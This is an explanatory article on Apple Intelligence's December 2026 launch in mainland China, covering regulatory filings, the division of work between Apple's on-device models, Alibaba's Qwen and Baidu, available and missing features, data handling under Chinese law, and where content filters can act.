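The most important omission from the approval is Siri AI, although some reports in July treated it as cleared. John Gruber rejected that reading at the time, and the dates support him. Apple presented Siri AI on 8 June 2026 and completed its filing on 8 July. If the case had been open since June 2025, officials had spent most of that time examining an older product. They are unlikely to have tested a new assistant, built on a different model, in the last four weeks.

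When Apple ruled out Siri AI for China in June, it also excluded that month's other new Apple Intelligence features, because it still had to meet regulatory requirements, according to 金融界's *苹果iPhone Duo国行版完成换证* (2026).

To offer Siri AI, Apple would probably have to change its existing filing or make a new one. Under the Interim Measures, officials can ask a provider to explain where its training data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works. Apple would have to answer those questions about a model it developed with Google.

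The iPad, Mac and Vision Pro still need their own clearance. Adding them may be fairly easy, because Apple could use much of the same software and the same partner, but it has not announced a date.

How much Apple can change the models before it has to go back to the CAC is not public. ChinaTechNews reported that Apple must let the Chinese government approve updates to its AI models, but the published rules are less sweeping. The Interim Measures provide for changes to a filing, and the standard requires the company itself to repeat its safety assessment after an important update. A company does not seem to need a new number for every update, since the iPhone permits still list Qwen under its 2023 number even though Alibaba has replaced the model behind that name several times since then.

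## Which parts run on Apple's model, on Alibaba's and on Baidu's?

Apple's own models appear to do most of the routine work on the phone. Qwen answers harder questions and creates new content when the user calls on it, and Baidu supplies image search. Many headlines credited Qwen with running all of Apple Intelligence in China, such as TNW's *Alibaba stock jumps 4% after Qwen is approved to run Apple Intelligence* (July 2026). In August, 快科技's *iOS 27代码确认：国行AI功能要上线了！iPhone 15 Pro及以上都能用* (2026) called Qwen the "underlying" AI of the system. The evidence since then points to a smaller role for Qwen.

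On 31 October, Apple wrote that its own models drive Apple Intelligence and that Qwen is part of "some" of the experiences, as 凤凰网 pointed out. Apple's *What's new in iOS 27*, a page for app developers, uses the word "powers" for Apple's own on-device model. Alibaba said in July only that Qwen would be "integrated into" Apple's features. Journalists wrote that Qwen "powers" them, which was partly understandable because Reuters did not reveal the existence of Apple's Chinese model until a month later.

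Apple has not published a list of which model handles which feature, so the table below combines its statements with journalists' tests of the beta. "Confirmed" means Apple or Alibaba has said so publicly, "reported" means journalists learned it from testing or from sources, and "inferred" means it best explains other facts.

| Task | Likely model or service | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Removing objects from photos | Apple's | Reported |
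| Live translation | Apple's | Reported |
| Proofreading and simple rewriting | Apple's | Reported |
| Summaries of emails and notifications | Apple's | Inferred |
| Genmoji (custom emoji made from a description) | Apple's | Inferred |
| Questions that Siri cannot answer itself | Qwen | Confirmed |
| Writing new text from an instruction | Qwen | Confirmed |
| Questions about what the camera sees | Qwen | Confirmed |
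| Making images in Writing Tools | Tongyi Wanxiang | Inferred |
| Finding pictures similar to what the camera sees | Baidu's | Reported |

The first three rows rest largely on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. Its article from the day of the announcement, *刚刚，国行 Apple 智能官宣，但满血 SiriAI 还得等* (2026), described a two-layer system, with Apple's models on the phone and Qwen in the cloud, and listed photo clean-up and live translation as running entirely on the phone. Its test of the first beta, *实测 iPhone 国行 AI* (2026), added basic text polishing to that list. Anyone with the beta could check these claims by trying the tools in flight mode.

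The evidence that summaries run on Apple's on-device model is less direct. That model summarizes notifications in other countries, and 爱范儿 found that notification summaries in the Chinese beta did not work until the phone had finished indexing its contents, which could take a day or two. A feature that simply sent the text to a server would probably not need to wait for indexing.

### Apple's own model for China

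On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that Apple had trained a large language model specifically for China (full story in The Standard). The people said Apple developed it in partnership with Alibaba, which also supported the training. Neither company responded to requests for comment, and Reuters could not say what role the model would play alongside the Chinese partners' models or how they would all work together. MacRumors' *Apple Trained Own AI Model for China Market With Help From Alibaba* called the model a break with Apple's earlier strategy of relying on Chinese companies' models.

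Part of this account no longer depends on anonymous sources. By the end of October, 爱范儿 had reported, based on official information, that the models on the phone were Apple Foundation Models, which Apple develops itself, and that Apple had tailored them for mainland China. These probably include the model that Reuters described. But Apple could also have trained a larger model for a later release, and nobody has publicly confirmed whether Reuters described one of the models on the phone.

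Alibaba's contribution is much less clear. "Trained with support" could mean at least three things:

- Alibaba supplies computing power, Chinese text and testing, and Apple trains a new model from scratch.
- A large Qwen model writes example answers, and Apple trains a smaller model to imitate them. This technique is called distillation.
- Apple takes the published parameters of a Qwen model and trains them further.

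In the first case, Apple's model would owe little to Qwen itself. In the third, the phone would run a descendant of Qwen under Apple's name, and the July headlines would be more accurate than they now look. 爱范儿's *国行iPhone用上AI不远了，揭秘苹果如何打造“中国特供”模型* (2026) emphasised that Reuters did not reveal where the model's original parameters came from or confirm that Apple had built on Qwen.

爱范儿 thought Apple's work with Alibaba most likely resembled its work with Google. For the newest Apple Intelligence outside China, Apple trained its third generation of models with help from Google's Gemini models and cloud computing, but decided on the design, training process and privacy rules itself. According to weijinresearch's *Apple Intelligence Faces Nvidia, Google, and China Roadblocks*, Apple's AI chief, Craig Federighi, told journalists that the company had not adopted the models Google offers to Gemini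 users. Apple would presumably like a similar arrangement in China, where depending on one supplier would be even more awkward. That makes the comparison plausible, but it is not evidence of what Apple and Alibaba did.

The Chinese on-device model is probably small. Outside China, the latest generation includes two models that run on the device:

| | AFM 3 Core | AFM 3 Core Advanced |
|---|---|---|
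| Total parameters | 3 billion | 20 billion |
| Parameters in use for a request | all 3 billion | 1 to 4 billion |

The larger model keeps all its parameters in the phone's flash storage, which is slower than working memory but holds more. For each request, it loads only the relevant groups of parameters into working memory. 快科技 reported that a more powerful on-device model would be limited to devices with 12 gigabytes of memory and still needed further review in China. The December release also has to run on the iPhone 15 Pro, which has 8 gigabytes, so a model of around three billion parameters is more likely.

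The accidental release of March 2026 required users to download roughly 9.5 gigabytes. An app that only passes requests to a server needs almost no download, so models running on the phone must have handled much of the work.

The download was also too large to be just one small language model. Three billion parameters at 4 bits each take up 1.5 gigabytes, less than a sixth of the total. The rest may have included image models, since the March version had Image Playground, and translation files, which 爱范儿 found to be about 2 gigabytes per language in November. The size doesn't show whose models they were, because a Qwen model with the same number of parameters and the same precision would be just as large. Apple may also have replaced the March files since then.

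### Where Qwen comes in

Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence are the three features that can use Qwen, but they also use Apple's technology. Writing Tools, for example, can polish a paragraph on the phone but uses Qwen to write a new one from an instruction.

Apple had already revealed this arrangement by mistake on 8 August, when it published a support guide in Chinese explaining how Mac users in mainland China could connect Qwen to Siri and Writing Tools. It withdrew the guide less than a day later. Users had to sign in to a Qwen account, and the setup closely resembled the ChatGPT extension in other countries, as MacRumors' *Apple Briefly Posts China Guide for Connecting Siri to Qwen AI* (2026) noted. This suggests that Qwen does not run all of Apple Intelligence in China, because Apple would be unlikely to write instructions for connecting a service that already did.

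The guide was also an early sign that Apple was preparing to bring the features to the Mac. In October, Apple said that the Mac and iPad would have to wait for further approval. On 9 November, the Shanghai office of the CAC said that Apple had registered Apple Intelligence for tablets, among other devices. The features appeared a week later in the test versions of iPadOS 27.3 and macOS 27.3, according to MacRumors. The local office handles the lighter registration procedure, so Apple may be reusing models that have already passed the full filing.

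In the first beta, Siri handled simple everyday questions and settings by itself, but when 爱范儿 asked for a four-day travel plan for Jiuzhaigou, a national park in Sichuan, it asked for permission to use Qwen. If the tester refused, Siri did not produce a plan. Apple's model apparently could not provide a longer answer without Qwen, at least for this kind of request.

爱范儿 reported, citing unnamed sources, that Apple Intelligence uses several Qwen models and that these will change as Alibaba updates them. Using several models suits a service that has to answer both quick questions and long ones, but it also means that a benchmark score for Alibaba's flagship is a poor guide to what an iPhone user gets. The Jiuzhaigou plan came back in seven or eight seconds and was much less detailed than the answers in Qwen's own app. A smaller model or a request from Apple for shorter answers could explain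 this.

Images are the one case where "Qwen" probably refers to another model, Alibaba's Tongyi Wanxiang. The composing function in Writing Tools carries Qwen's name and can make pictures as well as text, according to DoNews' *一文看清楚：iPhone 国行 AI主要有哪些功能*. The iPhone permits also list Tongyi Wanxiang, an image model that has no other obvious use, since Apple has left out Image Playground. Neither company has confirmed that Tongyi Wanxiang draws the pictures users request from Qwen, and some Qwen models may be able to make images themselves.

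Genmoji also produces pictures, but it probably uses an Apple model. According to 爱范儿, the newer version outside China relies on an Apple server model, and ChinaTechNews reported that this version would not be available in China. That leaves the older version, which Apple designed to run on the phone.

### Baidu's part

Baidu said in July that it was working with Apple but didn't say on what. Its role turned out to be narrow. Visual Intelligence in the beta has three buttons: "Ask", "Translate" and "Search". "Ask" sends the picture to Qwen, which can, for example, read an English menu and suggest dishes for someone who doesn't eat seafood. DoNews and 爱范儿 found that "Search" uses Baidu's image search by default to find similar pictures.

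Google's image search does this job outside China, and Apple had not yet reassigned it when the features leaked in March. The iPhone permits contain no filing number from Baidu because the filing rules cover AI that generates content, and an image search only finds existing pictures. Baidu can therefore take part without a generative model in the product.

Baidu is the default supplier of this kind of search, but not the only one. 爱范儿's tester had the shopping app Dewu on the phone, and it appeared as another search option and found similar goods for sale. Guitar Wiz, an app for looking up guitar chords, also appeared as an option. Apple seems to let any developer who adapts an app offer this kind of search.

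爱范儿 reported that Qwen handles text understanding and generation, and nothing in the October announcement or the November tests shows Baidu generating text for Apple. The screenshots from March, in which the assistant named Baidu's ERNIE as its model, would suggest a larger role for Baidu if they were reliable. Apple could have used ERNIE in an earlier version and replaced it later.

### Is there a Private Cloud Compute in China?

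Outside China, Apple's own servers handle tasks that are too large for the phone. In August, 爱范儿 noted that there was no public information on where Apple's cloud models for China would run or whether they would use the full Private Cloud Compute design. There is still little public information on either point, but several clues suggest that the first Chinese release doesn't use Apple servers for these tasks.

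The two-layer description from October includes the phone and Qwen but no Apple servers. TechNode's *iOS 27 Beta Code Points to China-Specific Apple Intelligence Setup* (2026) reports that code in the fifth iOS 27 beta included a privacy promise that the phone would process requests itself and not send them to Apple. But 快科技 reported from the same text that the phone would process instructions locally "first", which leaves open the possibility that a server would be used afterwards. It also expected Apple to leave out some features that depend on computing power abroad.

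Siri AI and the newer image tools, which use Apple's server models in other countries, are missing from the Chinese release. This is also consistent with Apple having no servers ready in China. But Apple held back all the features it had presented in June until it could satisfy the regulators, so these would be missing even if the servers were ready.

When Alibaba made its July statement, Saleem (2026), in *Apple Intelligence Turns To Alibaba's Qwen In China*, expected Apple to keep Private Cloud Compute for its own models and to treat Qwen like ChatGPT. This was a guess, but the Qwen accounts that Apple later introduced support it, because Apple uses them to treat Qwen as another company's service rather than an extension of the phone.

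The difference affects ordinary tasks such as summarising a long email, which an iPhone in Chicago would send to Apple's servers. If Apple has no such servers in China, an iPhone in Shanghai has to summarise the email itself, pass it to Qwen or decline. Apple has not explained which it does. DoNews described summarising reports several thousand characters long as a normal function of Writing Tools, without mentioning Qwen, so the phone can probably handle most of what people give it.

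### Was Apple the first foreign company with its own model in China?

Reuters wrote in August that the launch would make Apple the first foreign company with Beijing's approval to offer a proprietary AI model in China, and MacRumors repeated this as fact. The claim is doubtful for two reasons.

The CAC's notice of 15 July listed Samsung's service as well as Apple's. The South Korean company's filing reportedly has the same completion date, so Apple at best shares first place. The notice gives no technical details, so Samsung's service may build on a Chinese company's model, which would be a reason not to count it as proprietary.

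Eight months earlier, in November 2025, Mercedes-Benz's Chinese sales company completed a national filing for the model behind the voice assistant in its electric CLA. The assistant answers drivers and controls navigation and cabin functions. *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025), an announcement by the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, calls it the first such product from a foreign enterprise in the city and one of the first in the country. Mercedes-Benz expected to supply it to 70,000 cars a year by 2026.

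The Mercedes-Benz assistant uses Skylark, a model from ByteDance's Chinese company Douyin, so the assistant is arguably not the carmaker's own. By that standard, whether Apple was first depends on how it trained its model. Apple may well have been first if it trained the model from scratch and Samsung did not, but if Apple started from Qwen's parameters, its position would be much like that of Mercedes-Benz. Until the companies reveal more, it is safer to call Apple one of the first foreign companies to complete a filing for a generative AI service in China.

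Apple's separate filing shows that it offers more than a simple connection to Qwen, but not how much of the model is Apple's own work. As the Mercedes-Benz case shows, a company can go through the full procedure with a model that builds on someone else's, so the filing is consistent with Reuters' report.

### Could a large Qwen model run on the phone?

A day before the CAC published its list, the American startup PrismML released compressed versions of an open Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. TNW reported that compression shrank the model from about 54 gigabytes to under 4, small enough for an iPhone 15. Such a model has nine times as many parameters as Apple's first on-device model and could in principle answer some of the questions that now go to Alibaba's servers.

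The arithmetic shows how extreme the compression is. A gigabyte is a billion bytes, and each byte has 8 bits:

- Before: 54 billion bytes × 8 ÷ 27 billion parameters = 16 bits per parameter.
- After: 4 billion bytes × 8 ÷ 27 billion parameters = about 1.19 bits per parameter.

At under 1.2 bits per parameter, most parameters can have only about two possible values, such as plus and minus, compared with 65,536 at 16 bits. The remaining fraction of a bit can store shared scale factors. For instance, if every group of 128 parameters shares one 16-bit number that sets their magnitude, this adds 0.125 bits per parameter. The whole model then takes 27 billion × 1.125 ÷ 8 bytes, or about 3.8 gigabytes. PrismML may divide the space differently, but the example shows that the reported size is possible.

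Ordinary 4-bit compression would still leave the same model at 13.5 gigabytes, well above the 8 gigabytes of memory in an iPhone 15 Pro. Rounding every parameter to one of two values would shrink it further but make it less accurate, because most of the information in each parameter is lost. Developers usually have to adjust or retrain a model so that its parameters compensate for each other's rounding errors.

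Apple's Chinese service probably did not contain PrismML's compressed version of Alibaba's model when officials tested it, because Apple had reportedly completed its filing on 8 July, six days before PrismML released that version. TNW reported the release together with the Chinese approval, and its summary can easily give the impression that China had approved the compressed model for Apple Intelligence. TNW also said that Apple was reportedly in talks with PrismML about the compression technology. But Apple could use such technology on its own models, in any country, and PrismML did not need Apple's involvement to compress a model that Alibaba had already published.

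## What can users in China do with it, and what is missing?

iPhone owners in China will get roughly the Apple Intelligence that Americans received in late 2024. They will be able to translate conversations, remove strangers from photos, rewrite messages and pass harder questions to Qwen. They won't get Siri AI or Apple's image-making app.

As 爱范儿 pointed out, Apple promised on its Chinese website for more than two years that its devices were ready for Apple Intelligence, although buyers in China could not use it. On 31 October 2026, Apple announced on the same website that developers would get the first features on 4 November, in a test version of iOS 27.3, and everyone else would get them in December. Some English-language reports date the announcement 30 October because it was still that day in California.

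Apple has kept to this timetable so far. It released a third test version on 1 December, according to 快科技's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026), and the release candidate a week later. The only reviews of the features so far are of the test versions. The most detailed, by 爱范儿, appeared within a day of the first test version, and Apple may have since fixed some of the faults it describes.

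### Three ways to reach Qwen

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said Qwen would be "deeply integrated" across Apple's products, according to China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026). In practice, Qwen is available to users in three places, and only if they turn it on.

The first is Siri. A request that ends up with Qwen goes through these steps:

1. The user speaks to Siri, or double-taps the bar at the bottom of the screen and types.
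2. Siri tries to deal with the request itself.
3. If Siri judges that Qwen would do better, it asks for permission to pass the request on. A user who has not signed in to Qwen also has to do that.
4. Qwen writes the answer, and Siri displays it.

Users can also ask about a photo or a document, such as a PDF or a presentation. For example, someone reading a long rental contract could ask how much notice the tenant has to give. Siri asks for permission before it sends the file, as it does before sending a question.

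Users must sign in with either a Qwen account, which lets them look up earlier requests in Qwen's app, or their Apple Account, which lets them hide their email address from Alibaba. In other countries, people can use ChatGPT through Siri without an account.

Qwen makes up for Siri's lack of knowledge, but not for its difficulty in understanding and carrying out requests. In 爱范儿's test, Siri struggled with slightly indirect requests and could not carry out two tasks from one sentence. According to 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026), Apple says that Siri now handles halting speech better and keeps track of a conversation. Both accounts may be true, since following a conversation is a different skill from operating a phone.

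The second place is Writing Tools, the menu that appears when a user selects text. Its "Compose with Qwen" function generates new text or a picture from an instruction, such as a request for an invitation to a retirement party.

The third is Visual Intelligence. Users open it with the Camera Control button, the Action button or an icon in Control Center, point the phone at something and choose "Ask Qwen". The iPhone 15 Pro has no Camera Control, so its owners have to use one of the other two. 爱范儿's tester photographed a skincare product to ask about its main ingredients and what it was for.

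Qwen is an extension that users can leave switched off, and a person who never signs in to it still gets most of the features on Apple's list. That makes it hard to agree with Wang Xiaojie, an AI expert at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who called Qwen the "primary system-level AI backbone" of Apple's phones in China in Xinhua's report on the announcement.

### What works without Qwen

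Live Translation was one of the better features in 爱范儿's test. It took less than a second to translate everyday speech, and it was accurate enough for a conversation with a foreigner. It works in Phone, FaceTime and Messages. In Messages, the other person can have an Android phone, because the iPhone also translates ordinary text messages. Face-to-face conversations require AirPods Pro 2 or later, or the AirPods 4 with noise cancellation.

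Apple's list of apps for Live Translation does not include WeChat, which most people in China use for messages and many of their calls. An exporter in Shanghai could use Live Translation for a phone call with a customer in Texas, but might need another tool if the customer prefers WeChat.

How well Clean Up removes unwanted objects from photos depends heavily on the picture. When the tester removed a distant, clearly outlined figure from a plain background, the result was clean and the file shrank by only about 0.2 megabytes. When the background was a large area of grass and cobblestones, the tool left a noticeable blurred patch.

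The rewriting function in Writing Tools was less impressive. When the tester gave it a brusque message to a colleague whose proposal was late, even the "friendly" rewrite sounded stiff. The summaries were about as good as those of most chatbots. But the menu worked wherever the tester could enter text, including in WeChat and the office apps Feishu and DingTalk, so users don't have to copy messages into a chatbot and back.

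The rest of the list, which 凤凰网 gives in the most detail, consists mainly of tools for sorting and shortening information:

- Mail summarises messages, suggests replies and puts urgent messages first.
- The phone summarises notifications and highlights important ones. A Reduce Interruptions mode holds back the others.
- Photos finds pictures from a description in ordinary language and makes short films from them.
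- Notes and Phone summarise the transcripts of recordings and calls.
- The keyboard makes Genmoji.

Users can't search photos by description, make films or get notification summaries until the phone has finished indexing. Some of the first complaints after the public release may come from people whose phones are still indexing, so those features don't work yet. The first test version was a download of about 12 gigabytes, according to 爱范儿.

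### Who gets the Chinese version

The features run on the iPhones covered by the September permits, from the 15 Pro onwards. The owner has to set both the phone and Siri to English or Simplified Chinese.

Whether a phone runs the Chinese version or the foreign one is a separate matter. According to the rules that 爱范儿 obtained, the Chinese version applies if any one of these conditions is met:

- The owner bought the phone in mainland China.
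- The phone is in mainland China, and its owner has signed in to an Apple Account with a billing address there.
- The phone is in mainland China, and nobody has signed in to an Apple Account on it.

Xinhua gives a shorter rule that leaves out the third condition.

Suppose a woman from Chicago visits Shanghai for two weeks with her iPhone 17. She meets none of the conditions, because she bought the phone in the US and is signed in to an American account. Under these rules she keeps the foreign version, including Siri AI if she already has it. Siri may still be unable to pass her questions to ChatGPT, because OpenAI doesn't offer it in mainland China.

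If she signed out of her account in Shanghai, or signed in to a mainland Chinese one, the Chinese rules would apply to her phone. It is less clear what would happen when she flew home. 爱范儿 writes that people with the Chinese version keep it when they leave the country. That makes sense for a phone bought in China, but for the teacher it would mean taking the Chinese version back to Chicago, which Apple is unlikely to want. The second and third conditions depend on where the phone is now, so they probably stop applying when she leaves China.

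If an accountant in Hangzhou bought his iPhone 16 there, he gets the Chinese version whichever account he uses, even on a business trip to Tokyo. Switching to an American account wouldn't give him Siri AI. To use the foreign version at home, he would need both a phone bought abroad and a foreign account. With an ordinary iPhone 15, he would get neither version.

These rules make it hard for people in China to get round the restrictions with phones they already own. They do not affect most foreign visitors, so Apple does not have to disable features on their phones when they arrive.

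### What is missing

Siri AI is the largest missing feature. Apple designed it to understand what is on the screen, find information in the user's photos, emails and messages, and carry out tasks across several apps. The Chinese version also lacks the separate Siri app, according to 凤凰网, which cites MacRumors.

Apple will probably find it harder to get approval for Siri AI in China than to adapt it to simplified Chinese. Approval was also the harder part for the first features. Apple made Siri AI available in more languages on 26 October, five days before the Chinese announcement, and 爱范儿 reported that the overseas test version of iOS 27.3 supports traditional Chinese. Adding simplified Chinese should be a modest step after that.

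Chinese users may lose less than the list of functions suggests. In an example from 爱范儿, a user asks the phone to take the restaurant address a friend has just sent, add it to this evening's calendar and check how long the trip from the office will take. The assistant has to recognise the friend, find the address and enter the appointment. In China the address is quite likely to be in WeChat, and Apple can connect its own apps much more easily than other companies' apps. 爱范儿 also found that most users abroad have been unenthusiastic about Siri AI so far.

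The other features that Apple presented in June are missing too. iClarified's *iOS 27 Release Notes* (2026) lists new functions for editing images in Photos, for Messages and Mail, and for browsing in Safari. An Apple support page adds smaller ones, such as searching home security camera recordings and getting detailed image descriptions for people with impaired vision. Usage limits may apply to the camera search. 爱范儿 reported that Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, told investors that heavy users of Siri AI or advanced image editing will have to pay for a larger allowance.

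Users can make custom emoji with the older version of Genmoji and request pictures through "Compose with Qwen", but Image Playground and the newer version of Genmoji are missing.

In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that text generation would be "limited", according to ChinaTechNews, but did not explain how. Two weeks later, Apple announced that Qwen would write original text in Writing Tools, so "limited" did not mean that users could generate no new text at all. Bloomberg's source may have meant that Apple's own model would not write original text, or that the tools would refuse certain subjects.

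Siri AI is unavailable in China, and Hüber noted in *Qwen-Chatbot* that it was also still missing in the European Union. On its *macOS 27* page, Apple blames the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology platforms to open their products to competitors.

| On an iPhone | United States | European Union | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Apple Intelligence features | October 2024 | March 2025 | expected December 2026 |
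| Siri AI | yes, with a waiting list at first | no | no |
| Chatbot that Siri can consult | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | Qwen |
| Image Playground | yes | yes | no |
| Apple's reason for withholding Siri AI | – | Digital Markets Act | regulatory requirements |

In China, Apple needs official approval before it can launch a service. The EU's Digital Markets Act has no such approval procedure, so Apple itself decided that it could not release Siri AI there under the law's obligations. iPhone owners in both places lack Siri AI, but those in the EU have had the older features for about 20 months longer.

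### iPad, Mac and Vision Pro

The July clearance applied only to iPhones, but the first instructions for using Qwen were for the Mac. MacRumors reported that Apple published the guide in August and then withdrew it. According to the guide, users needed macOS 26.6 or later. Siri could then use Qwen to give more detailed answers and to analyse photos and documents, and Writing Tools could use it to generate text and images. Apple published no such guide for the iPhone or iPad.

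Twelve weeks later, Apple announced almost the same functions for the iPhone. The guide was largely right about how Qwen would work, but not about where it would appear first. The version number suggests that Apple had prepared the connection for Macs running the previous system, since macOS 27 did not come out until September. Apple may have hoped to launch earlier on the Mac, or simply wanted to include people who don't update straight away.

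The Shanghai registration and the November test versions have since brought the iPad and the Mac closer to getting the features. On 2 December, MacDailyNews still described both devices as waiting for clearance, but it may only have been repeating what Apple said in October. Apple could switch the features on with the 27.3 updates or with later ones.

There is less to go on for the Vision Pro, for which Apple has not given a date.

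## Who sees users' requests, and what content is filtered?

Alibaba can read whatever a user sends to Qwen, because its servers need readable text or pictures to produce an answer. Alibaba promises not to train its models on this material, but it did not say in its October statement when it deletes the material, and Chinese law lets the authorities demand it. The law also requires providers to keep banned political content out of answers. How Apple and Alibaba filter answers on the iPhone is still largely unknown.

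### One request, from Siri to Alibaba

An office worker in Nanjing who has been sleeping badly asks Siri what might help and attaches a PDF of her last medical check-up. In *实测苹果智能Beta*, 徐 (2026) asked the first test version a similar question, without an attachment.

Siri asks for her permission before it passes the question and the PDF to Qwen in Alibaba's cloud. If she refuses, Alibaba gets neither.

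If she agrees, she also has to sign in, and her choice of account affects how much other information Alibaba can link to the question. If she uses her Qwen account, the question is added to her other activity there. 徐 found that the conversation synchronised automatically with Qwen's own app, which opened when the user tapped the Qwen logo. The app could then use the user's earlier sleep records, exercise and habits to draw up a personal plan. In another of 徐's examples, a viewer asks Siri about a TV guest's clothes and then has the app find them on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site.

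If she signs in with her Apple Account and hides her email address, Alibaba learns less about who she is. Apple's sign-in system still gives each company a lasting code for each user, so Alibaba can tell that two requests came from the same person. Hiding her email address would not help much here, since the check-up report probably has her name on it.

On the day of the announcement, Alibaba promised not to use requests or answers for model training, according to 凤凰网's *阿里巴巴：千问将进入iPhone的Siri和写作工具，用户数据不用于训练* (2026).

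A promise not to train on conversations still allows them to be stored. The synchronisation that 徐 saw suggests that Alibaba stores at least some conversations, because the app could hardly display them otherwise.

Baptista reported for Reuters that Apple's withdrawn Mac guide had described a slightly wider ban that barred Alibaba from using the material to train or improve its models. "Improve" could cover other uses, such as employees reading conversations to find faults. Alibaba may have shortened the wording for its announcement, but the guide is no longer online to check.

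The promise also concerns requests made through Apple's features. If the woman in Nanjing taps the logo and types her next question in Qwen's app, the app's ordinary terms probably apply.

Baidu may receive data too, because pictures that people look up with "Search" in Visual Intelligence presumably go to Baidu by default. Alibaba's promises do not bind Baidu, which reportedly fell out with Apple in 2024 over keeping iPhone users' data. If a user picks a shopping app for the search instead, the picture presumably goes to that app's developer.

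### How the terms compare with ChatGPT's

The closest comparison is with ChatGPT on iPhones outside China, where the phone also passes requests to another company. Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* lists what OpenAI receives: the request, any attachments, and details such as the time zone, country, language, type of device and feature in use. Apple hides the user's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and passes on only an approximate location. The October statements don't include a similar list for Qwen.

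| | ChatGPT without an account | ChatGPT with an account | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | none | ChatGPT account | Qwen account or Apple Account |
| Storage of requests | only if the law requires it | OpenAI may log them | the Qwen app shows earlier requests; no stated time limit |
| Use for training | no | possible | no |
| IP address | hidden | hidden | not mentioned in the October statements |

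Qwen users get a stronger promise about training than people who sign in to ChatGPT, whose conversations OpenAI may use to improve its models. But using Qwen through Siri requires an account, and OpenAI gives its strongest guarantees to people who use ChatGPT through Siri without one. OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations* describes a ChatGPT account as optional, for people who want saved conversations or more powerful models.

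The permission prompt may also work differently for Qwen than for ChatGPT. Apple treats a request that names ChatGPT, such as "Ask ChatGPT to write a poem", as permission, and users can switch off the prompt for other requests. According to China Daily, Apple promised to ask before sending anything to Qwen. Apple mentioned no exceptions, but it may have left them out of a short announcement.

iPhone owners can check some of this for themselves. Apple lets them switch on a log, the Apple Intelligence Report, and export a file of the requests that went to Private Cloud Compute or ChatGPT. Apple's description does not mention Qwen. If the log covered Qwen as well, users in China could see when their phones had contacted Alibaba, though not what Alibaba did with the requests afterwards.

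### What Chinese law adds

Chinese law gives users considerable protection against companies and much less against the state.

Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, a company may collect only the data it needs and must not keep it longer than necessary. It needs separate consent to process sensitive information, such as health data, or to pass personal data to another company. Apple's pop-up therefore probably helps it meet a legal duty as well as keep a promise. Users can also ask a company for a copy of their data or tell it to delete that data.

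The Interim Measures, the 2023 rules behind the filing, forbid AI providers from collecting unnecessary personal data and from unlawfully keeping identifiable requests or passing them on. This doesn't stop providers from giving data to the police after a valid demand, which is lawful.

The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to store network logs for at least six months. These logs can show when an account connected and from which address, but the law does not expressly require the full text of every question. Since September 2025, AI-generated pictures have also had to carry hidden data that identify the provider and give the picture a number. If Alibaba recorded which account requested each numbered picture, it could trace a picture made with "Compose with Qwen" back to the user.

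The Interim Measures also require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and inform the regulator. If a user uses the service for something illegal, the provider must warn the user or restrict the account, keep the records and report the matter to the authorities.

Police and state security agencies can demand technical help and data from companies in criminal and national security cases. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires a "strict" approval procedure for such demands, but the agencies can generally approve them without a judge. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also broadly requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work.

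Imagine that the police in Nanjing are looking for the author of a leaflet, and suspect a man of writing it on his iPhone. What they could find out depends on the tool he used:

- If he used "Compose with Qwen" with his Qwen account, they could ask Alibaba for his account details, connection records and any stored text.
- If he signed in through Apple and hid his email address, they might also need Apple's help to connect the Qwen account with him.
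- If he only had Apple's on-device model polish his own draft, Alibaba would have no copy, and the police would probably need the phone.

Even in the last case, the safety logs that on-device services are supposed to keep might contain some record of his use. Apple has not said whether phones upload these logs, or whether the logs contain any of the user's text.

### Chinese iCloud data

Apple has stored its mainland Chinese customers' iCloud data in China since 2018. It says GCBD, a company from Guizhou province, operates iCloud there. Apple also moved the encryption keys for these accounts to China, which made both the data and the keys subject to Chinese law.

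A request to Qwen goes to Alibaba. But if the woman in Nanjing copies Qwen's advice into a note that syncs with iCloud, GCBD's servers may store a second copy.

iCloud has a record that Qwen on the iPhone does not yet have. In 2021, Nicas, Zhong and Wakabayashi of the New York Times compared Apple's own figures for the three years before and after the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017. Before it, Apple never gave the Chinese authorities the contents of an iCloud account, and it challenged 42 requests. Afterwards it provided contents in nine cases and challenged three requests. Apple told the newspaper that it had never compromised the security of its users' data in China.

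Those figures suggest that the law changed what Apple did, but they do not show mass access to iCloud accounts. Qwen has almost no record yet, because developers have had it on their iPhones only since 4 November. None of the reports on the launch or the early tests describes officials obtaining a user's request. That is too little evidence to infer either that the authorities read what people ask Siri or that they will not.

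### Where a filter can act

The Interim Measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that, for example, incites people to overthrow the political system or split the country. The tests before filing check whether a model complies, but the duty continues after launch. Take a user who asks Qwen what happened on Tiananmen Square in June 1989, when the army crushed a protest movement. A company can block or change the answer at three points:

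- **The prompt.** Software compares the question with a list of keywords, or a small model classifies it. If it finds a problem, the user gets a standard refusal and the question never reaches the main model. This is fast but crude. A filter that reacts to "4 June" may also block a message about a dentist's appointment.
- **The model.** Developers train it to refuse such questions or to give the official version of events. This is harder to notice, because a fluent answer can simply leave out the deaths.
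- **The answer.** A second program reads the text as the model writes it and can stop or replace it. In early 2025, users of DeepSeek's app saw answers on forbidden subjects appear and then vanish.

If the chatbot also searches the web, the results can limit the answer, since search engines in China already leave out banned pages.

Testers can use Alibaba's open models to try to tell these methods apart. They can download a Qwen model, run it without any extra filter and ask it the same questions as Qwen on an iPhone. If the downloaded model answers but the iPhone service refuses, a separate filter is a likely reason. The comparison is imperfect because Alibaba may use a different version of Qwen for Apple.

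Testers could check Apple's own models separately by putting a Chinese iPhone in flight mode and asking it to summarise an email about the 1989 protests, then doing the same with a foreign iPhone. The phone can't reach a server in flight mode, so a refusal would have to come from the phone itself. Testers would need many emails on sensitive subjects, and harmless ones for comparison, because models sometimes fail to summarise ordinary emails too.

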